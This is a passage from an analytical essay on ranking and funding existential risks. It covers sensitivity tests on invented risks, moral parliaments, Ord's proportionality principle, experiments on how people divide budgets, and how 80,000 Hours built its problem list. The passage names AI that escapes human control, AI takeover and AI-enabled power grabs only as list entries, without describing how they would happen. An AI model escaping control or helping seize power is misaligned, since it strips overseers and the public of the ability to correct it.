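It also weakens the case for dropping a risk from the list because its estimated probability is tiny. The last section dismissed a 0.0001% risk with a $50m budget because an extra million could buy at most 0.000002 points. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the estimate is badly wrong and the true risk is 0.1%. The average rises to 0.0011%, and an extra million could buy at most 0.00002 points, still far below B's 0.00015. But if the true risk were 1% instead of 0.1%, the limit would be 0.0002, and the risk would need proper assessment. That limit is generous because it assumes that money can remove a danger nobody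 has understood. The correction matters much less for A, B and C because they are larger. For example, a 1% chance that C is really 5% raises it from 0.5% to 0.545%.

### Testing C's lead over A

An easy test is to change one estimate at a time and see how far it has to move before the order changes. C's marginal value is 2.5 times A's, so any single error of that size is enough to change their order.

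| Estimate | Value used | A overtakes C if the true value is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of C | 0.5% | below 0.2% |
| C's tractability | 10% | below 4% |
| C's yearly spending | $50m | above $125m |
| Chance of A | 10% | above 25% |
| A's tractability | 2% | above 5% |
| A's yearly spending | $500m | below $200m |

Checking the accounts could probably rule out spending errors large enough to reverse the order. Ord says his risk estimates could be off by a factor of three, and an error of that size in either probability would reverse the order. Few people would claim to know a risk's tractability to within a factor of three.

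Several estimates can be wrong at once, so a fuller test gives each marginal value a range. Suppose the true values for A and C each have a 90% chance of lying within a factor of ten of the estimate, in either direction, and that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. In powers of ten, each range is plus or minus 1, so each value has a standard deviation of 1/1.645, or 0.61. The standard deviation of the difference between the two values is √2 times larger, or 0.86. C's lead is log 2.5, or 0.40, less than half of that, so the chance that C is truly ahead is only about 68%.

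| 90% range for each risk | C ahead of A | A ahead of B | C ahead of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 3 | 83% | 85% | 98% |
| Within a factor of 10 | 68% | 69% | 83% |
| Within a factor of 100 | 59% | 60% | 68% |

If the scores could be off by a factor of ten, the chance that the whole order C, A, B is right is about 41%, compared with 17% for an order chosen at random. C would need a 26-fold lead over A for 95% confidence that it ranks higher. A hundredfold lead would give 99% confidence, so 80,000 Hours' old practice of trusting only hundredfold differences looks reasonable by this measure.

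A donor who has to give $1m today and can learn nothing more should still choose C, because the ranges are equally wide and C's average is higher. But 68% is too low to treat the order as known, or to spend years training for C because of it.

Assuming independent errors may also understate how reliable the order is. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks too. If a person's general pessimism raises all their estimates by a similar factor, the order doesn't change. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors for A and C, the chance that C is ahead rises from 68% to 85%. One person's estimates for all the risks may therefore give a better order than a table assembled from different specialists who vary in pessimism, even if the specialists know more.

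Choosing the top item from a long list creates a bias called the optimiser's curse. Suppose the true value for each of ten obscure risks is 0.0003 points per million, and each estimate is equally likely to be three times too high or three times too low. At least one of the ten will almost certainly score 0.0009 and rank above a well-measured A at 0.0004, although A is the better choice. The remedy is to adjust uncertain estimates towards the typical value for such risks, with the largest adjustments for the least certain. Nobody has a good record of what is typical, so the size of this correction is a guess.

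### Tiers, and when to pay for better estimates

Ranking the risks in tiers avoids claiming more than the estimates support. The panel puts two risks in different tiers only if it is, say, 90% sure which ranks higher. When every estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten, being 90% sure requires a 13-fold lead, so A, B and C all belong in one tier. The choice between them can then depend on personal fit or a good project.

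Sorting risks into tiers can create false gaps between them. If the uncertainty is only a factor of three, C is clearly ahead of B, but the panel can't separate A from either of them. Putting A in the same tier as one then shows a gap between A and the other that the evidence doesn't support. A table of pairwise chances like the one above represents the evidence more accurately, though it is harder to present simply.

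The alternative is to improve the estimates. Critics of Ord's chapter complained that it doesn't cover how to divide effort between reducing risks and studying them. They wanted explicit calculations, including one of whether writing the book did more good than working directly on a risk would have.

Such a calculation depends on whether the research could change a decision. Suppose C is known to buy 0.001 points per million. A has a one in five chance of buying 0.0016 and otherwise buys 0.0001, which averages to the same 0.0004 as before. Without research, a donor gives to C. If a study could show A's true return, the donor would switch to A one time in five and gain 0.0006 points per million. The average return would then rise by 12%, to 0.00112, so the study is worth up to about 11% of the budget. A $500,000 study would pay for itself with a budget above roughly $4.7m, as long as returns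 don't diminish much. A donor with $1m would do better to skip it and give to C.

An imperfect study is worth much less. If it gives the right verdict 90% of the time in either case, the average return rises by less than 4%. At 80% it is worth nothing, because the donor would give to C whatever the study found. Even after a favourable verdict, the good case for A would have only a 50% chance of being true, and A's average return would be 0.00085.

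The tournament suggests that more debate about probabilities would be worthless. Its next batch of questions resolves in 2030, and the results may or may not show whose long-range forecasts deserve trust. Research on budgets, or on what a particular project achieves, looks more useful. *AI as Normal Technology*, a paper that predicts AI will transform society over decades, treats reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right.

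### Resilience without probabilities

Some people would stop estimating these probabilities, or at least stop using them. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes that case for AI. Ord's critics made it more broadly, though the four disagreed about whether unreliable numbers were better than none. They compared existential catastrophes to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks that had trusted their calculations needed rescue, and concluded that humanity should prepare to withstand shocks it can't predict. That means protecting food, water, medicine and shelter so that some people survive, and energy and knowledge so that they can rebuild. The critics proposed raising resilience to an acceptable level, which they didn't specify, and only then working on specific risks.

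For $1m a year, the refuges in the earlier table of projects cut every risk by a ten-thousandth, which lowers total risk by 0.0013 points. That figure hardly depends on how total risk is divided among A, B and C, so a funder who had swapped the probabilities of A and B would lose nothing. Refuges might also help against dangers missing from the list. If those amount to 3 points, roughly Ord's figure for unforeseen risks from human activity, the same proportional cut adds about 0.0003 points to the reduction.

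But the funder still has to compare the refuges with other uses of the money. The refuges beat average work on C, which is worth 0.0009 points, only if they remove a ten-thousandth of each risk. If they remove half as much, average work on C is better. And if A would end in a dystopia or a hostile AI that no refuge could keep out, the refuges have no effect on A and their value drops to about 0.0003, below average work on either C or A. So the case for refuges depends on how likely A is compared with everything else, which is the kind of estimate that resilience was supposed to make unnecessary. Setting an "acceptable level" of resilience requires the same comparison, because resilience is high enough when the next million would do more good elsewhere.

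A different argument for resilience starts from disagreement about AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) want a broad portfolio of defences, with alignment as only one part. They call resilience "the most neglected component today" and say it must become central. One reason is that they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, in which case a society can't rely on every copy being safe or in safe hands. *AI as Normal Technology* adds that drastic measures meant for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

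This is a reason to favour options that do tolerably well whoever is right, even if the two sides can't agree on a probability. It still leaves two of ITN's terms open. If resilience to AI receives $20m a year, a funder still needs to know how much of the risk it could address and what another $20m would achieve. Much of what such work would prevent, such as disruption to institutions, may fall well short of an existential catastrophe. The work is still valuable, but it may not rank high on a list of existential risks.

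### What the value of the future does to the order

People who agree on every fact may still disagree about how much humanity's future is worth, but this need not change the order of risks. If an existential catastrophe would destroy a future worth V, a million spent on C is worth 0.001 points of V and a million spent on A is worth 0.0004. Spending on C is therefore 2.5 times as good as spending on A, whether V is ten billion lives or ten million billion.

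In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that many calculations make V far too large. He examines Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate for a $250bn programme that cuts biological extinction risk by 1%. With the highest of their three estimates of that risk, the programme costs between $0.125 and $5 per year of life saved. Their calculation assumes that humanity will survive another million years unless a biological catastrophe ends it. Thorstad adds background risk, the risk of extinction from all other causes. If total risk is 20% a century, humanity probably won't last long even if it avoids a biological catastrophe, and the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the programme protects only the present century, which he thinks more realistic, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. By comparison, good global health charities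 save a year of life for about $100.

Background risk can thus decide whether a donor should fund existential risk work at all, but it still leaves the order of A, B and C alone, unless some of the work protects later centuries too. The simplest model in *High risk, low reward* shows how much that exception matters. In it, every century of human life has value v and carries the same risk r. Lowering this century's risk by a small amount d is then worth

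d × v / r

The multiplier v/r is 5 centuries' worth of value for a pessimist who puts r at 20%, and 100 centuries' worth for an optimist who puts it at 1%.

Cutting risk by a small fraction in every century is worth about 1/r times as much as making the same cut in this century alone, so 5 times as much for the pessimist and 100 times for the optimist. Suppose one project cuts this century's risk by a thousandth, and another, perhaps a treaty, cuts every century's risk by a ten-thousandth. The pessimist should value the treaty at half as much as the other project, and the optimist at ten times as much. Few treaties last for ever, which reduces the optimist's figure much more than the pessimist's.

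The choice of r for distant centuries is disputed. A commenter on Thorstad's earlier essay objected that a risk of one in 10,000 per century sounds small but leaves almost no chance of surviving ten billion years, which the commenter found absurd. If long-run risk falls much lower than that, V grows and so does the bonus for lasting protection. The order of A, B and C again stays the same, unless one of them is the danger humanity has to get past before the risk can fall.

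### Values that change the order

V cancels only if every catastrophe destroys the same thing and the assessor cares only about that thing. The table uses invented numbers to show how the marginal values change under other views.

| What the assessor counts | C | A | B | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All existential catastrophes equally | 0.0010 | 0.0004 | 0.00015 | C, A, B |
| C destroys only a third of the future's value | 0.0003 | 0.0004 | 0.00015 | A, C, B |
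| Only the deaths of people now alive, where nine tenths of A is a dystopia that kills nobody | 0.0010 | 0.00004 | 0.00015 | C, B, A |
| Suffering: 2% of A's catastrophes are 100 times as bad as extinction | 0.0010 | 0.0012 | 0.00015 | A, C, B |
| The low end of each range, where B is certain to within a factor of 2 and the others to within 10 | 0.00010 | 0.00004 | 0.00008 | C, B, A |

The second row could describe a collapse after which a poorer civilisation carries on. C ranks below A if it destroys less than 40% of what A destroys.

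Giving weight to present deaths also means counting disasters that humanity would survive, which an existential risk list leaves out. Grilo estimates that extinction is 9.5 times as likely from AI as from nuclear war, but he puts the chance of losing between 10% and 95% of humanity at 9.2% for nuclear war and 2.4% for AI. If deaths are spread evenly within his ranges, as he assumes, the expected death toll from catastrophes that kill over a tenth of humanity is 8.3% of humanity for AI and 5.2% for nuclear war. This reduces AI's lead from 9.5 times to 1.6 times, so a modest difference in tractability or spending could put nuclear war first.

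The row for suffering shows how a small probability can change the order of a list. A 2% chance that A's catastrophe is of the terrible kind is enough, and there is no evidence for either that 2% or the factor of 100. For somebody who finds such outcomes a thousand times as bad as extinction, 0.2% would be enough. Vast suffering is still worth considering, but anyone who includes it should show the order with and without it.

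The last row shows one form of ambiguity aversion, the wish to avoid bets whose odds nobody knows. Thorstad lists it among the possible objections to existential risk work, along with aversion to risk and to tiny chances of enormous gains. A rule against tiny chances can't rank risks sensibly until somebody decides whose total spending it applies to. A million dollars spent on C has about one chance in 100,000 of preventing a catastrophe, and the same sum spent on A has about one in 250,000. A donor who ignores anything below one in 150,000 would keep C and reject A. But if ten such donors pool a million dollars each, their chance with A is about one in 25,000, so they would keep A under the same rule, even though each million pays for the same work as before.

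Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that much of the field has settled such questions in its definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. A billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress would therefore count as one, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree, and recommend separating the study of extinction from judgements about which futures are good. A ranking can partly do this by giving each risk separate figures for extinction, collapse, dystopia and stagnation, so that readers can apply their own weights.

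### A parliament of moral views

A funder who is unsure which of these views is right could combine them by averaging the value each assigns to an option, weighted by how likely the view is to be right. But views with huge stakes then dominate the average. Suppose a funder gives a 99% probability to a view that counts only the eight billion people alive and 1% to one that also counts 10 million billion future people. After weighting, the second view's stakes are still more than 12,000 times as large, so it determines nearly all of the result.

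Bostrom and Ord proposed a moral parliament to avoid this. Each view gets imaginary delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates debate, bargain and vote. A view with 1% of the probability gets 1% of the seats, however high the stakes are under that view.

Suppose half the delegates in a parliament count all existential catastrophes equally, 30% count only the deaths of people now alive, and 20% care only about vast suffering, which they expect only from A. On the table's figures, the first two groups prefer C to A, so C wins with 80% of the votes to 20%. C wins as long as the suffering view holds less than half the seats. This is useful because a funder can be very unsure about ethics and still be confident that the suffering view deserves less than half.

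Simple majority voting would give the 20% no influence, however strongly they felt. To avoid this, some versions give each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, so the minority has something to bargain with. Its delegates might support C in exchange for a promise that any money spent on A goes to preventing the worst outcomes.

The method has serious limits. Somebody has to choose the number of seats, and there is no agreed way to measure the probability that a moral view is correct. With three views and no majority, votes can cycle, as they did with size, neglectedness and soonness. If the parliament follows its largest party, splitting the 50% group into two slightly different versions of 25% each gives control to the 30% who count only present deaths. And because the delegates are imaginary, one analyst writes both sides of every bargain and can easily make them agree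 on what the analyst already wanted.

Real people could take the seats instead, which is closer to what Cremer and Kemp want. They accept that a view's popularity doesn't make it correct, but think it dangerous to let a small, unrepresentative group decide which risks everyone should bear. A citizens' panel would raise disagreements that analysts had missed. People who don't yet exist couldn't take part, so the panel would still have to decide how many seats, if any, to reserve for them.

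## Turning the ranking into a division of money

A ranking such as C, A, B shows a funder where the next dollar should go, but not how much each risk should get in total. Suppose a government controls all of the $1,550m a year that the world spends on the three invented risks. It can't sensibly give everything to C, which is only a 0.5% risk. It also can't sensibly divide the money by rank, say 3:2:1, because the ranking would be the same whether C led by 1% or by a factor of a thousand.

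### The principle of proportionality

Ord proposes a "principle of proportionality", quoted in *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*. When risks are equally tractable, or their tractability is unknown, each one's share of the world's spending should match its share of the danger, measured by how much it adds to total risk. A 10% risk should then get about twenty times as much as a 0.5% risk.

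The principle follows from logarithmic returns in a few steps. The value of an extra dollar on a risk is proportional to I × T / R, where I is the risk's importance, T its tractability and R the money it receives. If this value is higher for A than for B, the government can lower total risk by moving a dollar from B to A. It can stop only when the last dollar does equal good everywhere:

I_A × T_A / R_A = I_B × T_B / R_B = I_C × T_C / R_C

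Spending must therefore be proportional to I × T. If T is the same for every risk, it cancels, which leaves Ord's principle. Neglectedness doesn't affect the division because the government chooses R instead of taking it as given.

Ord states the principle without deriving it, and credits Cotton-Barratt in an endnote. Critics of the chapter looked for the original source, and the best candidate they found was an article in which Cotton-Barratt offers the idea only as a conjecture. He argues there that returns in research fields are roughly logarithmic whether researchers tackle the best-value problems first, the easiest first, or all of them at once. He does not analyse the case where researchers know how much good each solution would do but not how hard it is to find. He conjectures that they should then work on every problem in parallel, with resources in proportion to the benefits.

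The critics were right that this is weak support for a rule about the whole world's spending, but the missing proof is easy to supply, at least for a budget that is divided once. The assumption of logarithmic returns is a bigger weakness.

### Two ways to correct the world's portfolio

A, B and C are not equally tractable, so the government should use I × T. Kwa's essay *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* compares two causes, one 300 times as large as the other but 100 times less tractable. By the same calculation, the larger cause gets three times as much money.

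| Risk | Size × tractability (points) | Ideal spending | Actual spending | Gap | Ideal divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | $775m | $500m | +$275m | 1.55 |
| B | 0.15 | $581m | $1,000m | −$419m | 0.58 |
| C | 0.05 | $194m | $50m | +$144m | 3.88 |

Ord advises individuals and groups to help bring the world's portfolio into line with the ideal. A donor could take this to mean funding A, which is short of the most money, or C, which has the largest ratio of ideal to actual spending.

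Only the ratio matches marginal value. C's ratio is 2.5 times A's, and an extra million dollars does 2.5 times as much good in C as in A. The gap in dollars measures how much more a risk could receive before reaching its fair share. That matters to a government with $419m to move out of B, but not to someone with $1m.

In practice nobody may be able to cut B's budget. New money can still bring the world to the ideal proportions, and the ranking then becomes a schedule:

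- The first $75m goes to C, which brings its marginal value down to A's.
- The next $1,042m goes to A and C together, with four dollars for A to every one for C.
- After that, B has its turn, and every further $100m is split into $50m for A, $37.5m for B and $12.5m for C.

A donor with $1m falls within the first step and should give all of it to C, even though the world as a whole needs a portfolio. This agrees with Ord's view, also quoted in *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, that individuals and smaller groups will probably do best by concentrating on a single risk.

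### If returns are not logarithmic

Under logarithmic returns, doubling the money spent on a risk halves the value of the next dollar. For other rates, we can write the value of an extra dollar as b / R^η, where R is the money spent on the risk, b reflects the risk's size and tractability, and η (eta) sets how quickly returns diminish. The ideal spending is then proportional to b^(1/η). The table shows how this divides a budget between a 10% risk and a 3% risk that are otherwise alike.

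| Returns | η | Share for the 10% risk | Share for the 3% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminish faster than logarithmic | 2 | 65% | 35% |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 77% | 23% |
| Square root | 0.5 | 92% | 8% |
| Diminish more slowly still | 0.375 | 96% | 4% |
| Linear (don't diminish) | 0 | 100% | 0% |

People might defend any row except the linear one. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on this family of curves, reports that Open Philanthropy used 0.375 to model the returns of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, but thinks of its own grantmaking as logarithmic by default. Wagner-Döbler found square-root returns in young scientific fields. Cotton-Barratt got something close to them in a small simulation of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, with researchers working on all of them equally. Doubling total effort from 1,000 units to 2,000 lowered the value of further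 effort by a factor of only 1.4. He suspected this was an artefact, because the simulated field ran out of problems, while researchers in real fields tend to find new ones.

The post also suggests how a funder might estimate η. It shows that these curves arise when opportunities follow a power law, with a few excellent ones and many poor ones. If a funder doubles the amount of good it requires per dollar and the opportunities that still qualify can absorb half as much money, returns are logarithmic. If they can absorb only a quarter as much, returns grow with the square root of spending.

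With square-root returns, C's ideal budget rises from $194m to $508m and B's falls from $581m to $229m, while A's hardly changes, at $813m. The order of the ratios is still C, A, B, as it would be for any value of η above zero. Ranking the risks therefore requires much less knowledge than dividing the money. A funder can be fairly sure that C should get more money without knowing whether it should get four times as much or ten.

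### When survival chances multiply

Elga and colleagues derive a rule for the linear case. Each dollar spent on a risk raises the chance of surviving it by the same amount, however much others have spent, but humanity has to survive every risk. The aim is to maximise

(s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × … × (sₙ + aₙvₙ)

Here s is the chance of surviving a risk with no extra spending, v is the money spent on reducing it, and a is its "addressability", the gain in survival per dollar. The risks are independent, and the budget is too small to eliminate any of them.

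What matters is the ratio s/a, which the paper calls complacency. A low ratio means that humanity's chances are poor, or that money improves them a lot, and the next dollar should go to the risk with the lowest ratio. Each dollar raises that risk's ratio by one, so eventually it draws level with the next lowest. From then on the two share the money equally, until they draw level with a third. If the budget T ends up divided among k risks, each of them gets

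v = T/k + (average ratio of the funded risks − its own ratio)

For example, humanity might have a 70% chance of surviving one risk and an 80% chance of surviving another, with each $1m spent on a risk raising its survival chance by 0.19 percentage points. Dividing each chance by the gain per $1m gives ratios, in millions of dollars, of 0.70/0.0019 = 368 and 0.80/0.0019 = 421. The first $53m of a $100m budget goes to the more dangerous risk, and the two risks share the other $47m equally. They receive about $76m and $24m in total, which raises the chance of surviving each to 84.5%.

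| Division of $100m | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|
| $76m and $24m | 71.4% |
| All to the more dangerous risk | 71.2% |
| $50m and $50m | 71.2% |
| All to the safer risk | 69.3% |

The ideal division beats an even one by only a quarter of a percentage point. Giving everything to the safer risk does about two points worse, so in this case avoiding the wrong extreme matters much more than finding the ideal division.

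### Why the two rules seem to disagree

Ord's principle spreads money over every risk. The linear model, applied to A, B and C at their present marginal values, would at first put all of it into C. C would have to receive about $125bn before its ratio matched A's, but $500m would be enough to eliminate C, and the money would then go to A.

This is typical of small risks. If none is above 10%, the multiplication changes the relative value of a dollar by at most 11%. So if returns are linear and one risk falls by over 11% more points per dollar than any other, it should get all the money until it is eliminated. In the 70% and 80% case, both risks were large and fell by the same number of points per dollar, so the multiplication could justify splitting the money even without diminishing returns.

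Both rules test whether any dollar could do more good elsewhere, and a funder can use them together. Dividing each risk's I × T by the chance of surviving that risk changes the ideal budgets from $775m, $581m and $194m to about $806m, $561m and $182m. Ord's principle already includes this adjustment, because it uses a risk's contribution to total risk rather than its plain probability. For risks of this size, the adjustment moves $31m towards A, much less than the amount that shifts between B and C depending on whether returns are assumed to be logarithmic or square-root. Elga and colleagues call linear returns unrealistic in most real situations, and say that their method could accommodate diminishing returns with some added complexity.

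### How people divide the money

The same paper tested whether people divide money well when the overall chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each risk. Across two experiments, 2,072 people in the United States passed an attention check and completed the task. Each imagined running an organisation with $100m to divide among three risks. They saw the chance of each disaster and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that chance, and their goal was to minimise the chance that any disaster happened. Each person received six of 120 randomly generated problems, with survival chances from 1% to 99%.

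In the first experiment, the 783 participants divided the money too evenly. The paper measures evenness by entropy, which is zero when one risk gets everything and 1.10 when all three get the same. The ideal divisions averaged 0.83, while the participants' divisions averaged 1.03. Some of this difference may come from averaging, since combining the answers of two people who each back a different risk gives a more even division than either person chose.

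The other error was that people paid too little attention to how likely humanity already was to survive each risk. They did give more to risks that money could reduce cheaply, as they should. The researchers fitted a simple model, with one weight for addressability and another for baseline survival, to both the ideal answers and people's answers. People's weight for addressability was about 80% of the ideal, but their weight for baseline survival was only 27% of the ideal.

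The second experiment tested whether participants had been confused by having to convert chances of disaster into chances of survival, by instead describing what money would do to the chance of avoiding each disaster. It had 797 participants. A further 492 also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply that chance, so they didn't have to do the hardest part of the calculation themselves. Neither version helped. The fitted weight on baseline survival fell from 0.97 to 0.34 and 0.40, even further below the ideal of 3.63. The multiplying factor also seems to have confused people, since 59% of those who saw it failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other groups.

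The paper's comparison of average allocations under the three descriptions could not have found a difference, because three shares of one budget always average a third. Its p-value of 1.00 is therefore not evidence that the description had no effect. The fitted weights are better evidence, as are the correlations of 0.83 and 0.90 between the original answers and the reworded ones.

The participants were members of the public, and Elga and colleagues want to see the results repeated with policymakers. The random problems also included risks far larger than most estimates of real ones. For risks below 10%, neglecting baseline survival would do little harm. Spreading money evenly could do more harm, though less if returns diminish than in the experiment, where they were linear.

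### Comparing whole budgets

The researchers conclude that people should not choose among existential risk projects one at a time, as they might choose groceries by price per ounce. They recommend showing decision makers several complete divisions of the budget, each labelled with its effect on overall risk. They didn't test whether this leads to better choices, but it spares people the calculation they got wrong. Such a set of options might look like this for the invented risks, with logarithmic returns.

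| Division of $1,550m | A | B | C | Fall in total risk compared with now (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | $500m | $1,000m | $50m | 0 |
| In proportion to size | $1,148m | $344m | $57m | 0.02 |
| Equal shares | $517m | $517m | $517m | 0.04 |
| In proportion to size × tractability | $775m | $581m | $194m | 0.11 |

The best division lowers total risk as much as adding about $315m a year to the present budgets in their current proportions. Ord's default, to divide by size when tractability is unknown, hardly improves on the status quo here and does worse than equal shares. This is partly because the smallest risk in this example happens to be the most tractable, but it shows how far the default can fall short of the best division. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* suggests that when nobody knows the tractabilities, the ideal portfolio might include substantial spending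 on finding out how to make the risks more tractable. If a government that now divides by size merely learned the existing tractabilities, and could move the money accordingly, it would lower risk as much as roughly $250m a year of extra funding would.

Whole budgets also make it easier to account for spending that has several effects. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* objects that a dollar of pandemic preparedness lowers the chance of mild, catastrophic and extinction-level pandemics at once, so there is no separate budget for each. An estimator who works out the total risk under a complete plan doesn't have to assign that dollar to only one kind of pandemic.

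Sometimes funders must buy a project entirely or not at all, and then comparing whole plans is the only safe method. For example, a funder with $100m might have a list headed by a $60m project that removes 0.09 points, followed by two $50m projects that each remove 0.06. The first project removes the most per dollar, but buying it leaves $40m, too little for either of the others. Buying the other two instead removes 0.12 points.

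Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, find a subtler version of this problem, which arises even without a fixed budget. In one example, two catastrophes would each halve consumption at some future date. Society would give up as much as 40% of its consumption to avert one, but only 60% to avert both. If each costs 35% to avert, each is worth averting when considered alone. Yet society does best by averting only one, because paying for it leaves people poorer and makes the second payment hurt more. In another example with three catastrophes, averting the first has by far the largest benefit relative to its cost, and is the right choice if society can avert only one. But the best plan overall is to avert the second and third and leave the first.

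Their main model concerns repeated losses of consumption, not extinction, and the effect depends on costs that are large relative to the economy. The $1,550m spent on A, B and C is less than 0.002% of world output, so a funder can ignore the effect when choosing among them. It could matter for something as expensive as giving up a major technology worldwide. To find the best plan, Martin and Pindyck can rule out any project that isn't worth its cost alone, but in general they have to compare every combination of the rest. A computer can easily compare the 1,024 combinations of ten projects, but someone has to estimate what each combination would cost and achieve.

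## How published rankings were made

The best-known published lists of large risks were made with simpler methods than comparing whole budgets. Some rely on one person's judgement, and others on a panel's ratings or a grid of likelihood against impact. To judge such a list, a reader needs to know what its compilers ranked, what unit they used, how they combined the frameworks, and what they left out.

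### 80,000 Hours: from scores to judgement

80,000 Hours ranks problems of many kinds, including existential risks, by how much good one more person could do by working on them. It used to publish numbers, and readers could take a quiz to see how the results changed with their own assumptions. According to EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the 2016 figures implied that AI risk was over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, the lowest-rated area. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* announced a later version of the method, which replaced the qualitative score for solvability with the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. The log scores that put the invented risks in the order C, A, B come from that version.

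The site also summarised each problem in words, but these summaries didn't explain the order. A forum user, OmariZi, noticed that nuclear security ranked second, above factory farming. Yet the site described the impact of both as "large", and rated factory farming as more neglected and at least as tractable. On those ratings, factory farming should have ranked higher whatever weight a reader gave to each factor. 80,000 Hours replied that the ranking was partly an overall judgement call, and that by its numbers the scale of AI risk was 100 to 1,000 times that of factory farming. This explains why AI ranked above factory farming, but not why nuclear security did.

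Arden Koehler described on the Effective Altruism Forum how 80,000 Hours made its list. As the "point person", she surveyed staff and outside advisers about their personal rankings, discussed the results with colleagues, and then decided how to combine them. The organisation had "no formula" for this and did not publish the surveys. Koehler said her own views probably had an outsized influence. She also started from the previous list and adjusted it in response to new evidence.

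She gave two reasons for dropping the numbers: the rough calculations behind them had not been driving the organisation's views, and the results looked more precise than they were. The first reason is more awkward, because anyone who had carefully checked the scores had been checking something that didn't determine the order. Dropping the scores made the published account more accurate but left readers with less to check.

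Vasco Grilo, whose question had prompted the explanation, encouraged 80,000 Hours to try combining the rankings with a formal rule, as forecasters usually do, and see whether the result differed. He acknowledged that he knew of no research comparing formal and informal methods for small numbers of forecasts. He also suggested building a weighted model from the factors that actually drove the organisation's views, and making separate rankings for separate aims. He guessed that biological risk would rank first for global catastrophic risk over the next few decades, and AI first for extinction risk this century.

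Other commenters asked whose judgement the list reflected. One noted that the six advisers named on the site were all closely connected to effective altruism. Koehler answered that there were many more advisers, and that she had no formal approach to choosing between people who shared the organisation's values and experts who didn't. She was unsure whether a team with two researchers should prioritise building another weighted model, which she expected would again look misleadingly precise.

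The worry about false precision applies much less to the surveys than to scores, because a count of advisers implies no precision about the risks themselves. If nine in ten advisers put risk A above risk B, readers could trust that part of the order more than if only six in ten did.

The best argument for publishing rough numbers is that they help readers weigh personal fit against a problem's rank. 80,000 Hours tells readers that they may have 100 times the impact in an opportunity that suits them better. Under the old scheme, readers could add up to 4 points for fit, which also represented a factor of 100, and compare the totals. The present list doesn't show how far apart the problems are, so somebody well suited to a problem near the bottom can't tell whether fit makes up for its lower rank. Even a rough label such as "about ten times" beside each large gap would help.

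### What moved on the list, and why

In October 2024, 80,000 Hours announced in *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* that it had added factory farming to its top problems and removed climate change. It now considered factory farming roughly on a par with smaller existential risks, such as nuclear weapons. It listed reasons to prioritise factory farming, including doubts about whether anyone can predictably influence the distant future, but gave no rate for trading animal suffering against the possible loss of humanity's future.

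Climate change moved down partly because extreme warming had become less likely and yearly funding had nearly doubled, from about $640bn to $1,265bn. The new figure is more than 3,000 times the $410m for factory farming. The growth in funding alone would have been a weak reason for the move, because a doubling takes only 0.6 points off a problem's score on the old log scale, and the organisation used to treat gaps of up to 3 points as close calls.

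Estimates of funding and staffing also depend heavily on what counts as work on a problem, and the final ranking doesn't show which estimates were used. The same article puts climate funding at about ten times the world's spending on biosecurity, which implies roughly $125bn for biosecurity. The FAQ for the current list gives $1bn to $2bn a year for preventing engineered pandemics. Both may be right, since biosecurity includes a lot of ordinary disease control, but the choice between them changes the neglectedness of pandemics by a factor of around 100. For AI, the FAQ counts fewer than 10,000 people working to reduce the risks, while 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* counts about 1,000 working on alignment and control.

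In June 2025, 80,000 Hours changed its list of problems, mostly by redefining the boundaries between them. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* explains the changes.

- It added **AI-enabled power grabs**, in which a small group uses AI to seize and keep power, near the top.
- It merged **nuclear weapons** into great power conflict, because nuclear risks are a major part of the most worrying wars.
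- It removed **"meta" problems**, such as improving how institutions make decisions, because it had always been hard to rank these against the problems they help to solve.

The main AI entry had mostly concerned systems that pursue goals of their own, so power grabs are largely a new danger. 80,000 Hours wasn't sure how likely or severe they were, but thought they might be a better problem to work on than AI takeover because so few people worked on them. It also said that they might not add much danger if people dealt with the other problems on the list. Their contribution to total risk could therefore be well below their probability.

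Merging nuclear weapons with great power conflict avoids counting the same war twice, but it puts some nuclear risk under the wrong heading. The organisation had earlier guessed that only half of the direct existential risk from nuclear weapons comes from escalation in a major conflict. Someone who wants to prevent false alarms may not think to look under great power conflict.

The meta problems resemble the war factor W, since they affect total risk only through other items. 80,000 Hours moved them to a different part of its site, which is close to keeping separate lists of risks and factors. But it wasn't consistent, because it kept great power conflict on the main list even though one reason it gives for including it is that rivalry speeds up dangerous arms races.

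In March 2026, the list began with AI that escapes human control, followed by AI-enabled power grabs and then pandemics. A group of newer concerns came next, including AI-designed weapons and the moral status of digital minds. Great power war, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change followed in that order. An AI-designed virus could belong under pandemics or AI-designed weapons, and the list has no rule for choosing between them.

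The organisation says it compares problems mainly by scale, neglectedness and tractability. It also considers how soon problems could arrive, arguing that AI's could come before anyone is sure how serious they are, but it doesn't explain how much priority this adds. Values also affect the ranking, and it thinks global health might come first for readers who reject its views on AI, existential risk, future generations and animals.

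80,000 Hours is "pretty sure" that the order of its list is wrong in some ways. Since April 2025, it has not actively investigated problems unrelated to advanced AI, so its views on those depend mostly on old research. The list might therefore not change if someone found a cheap new way to reduce another risk, though 80,000 Hours would probably notice a similar discovery about AI.

### A panel of 272 AI experts

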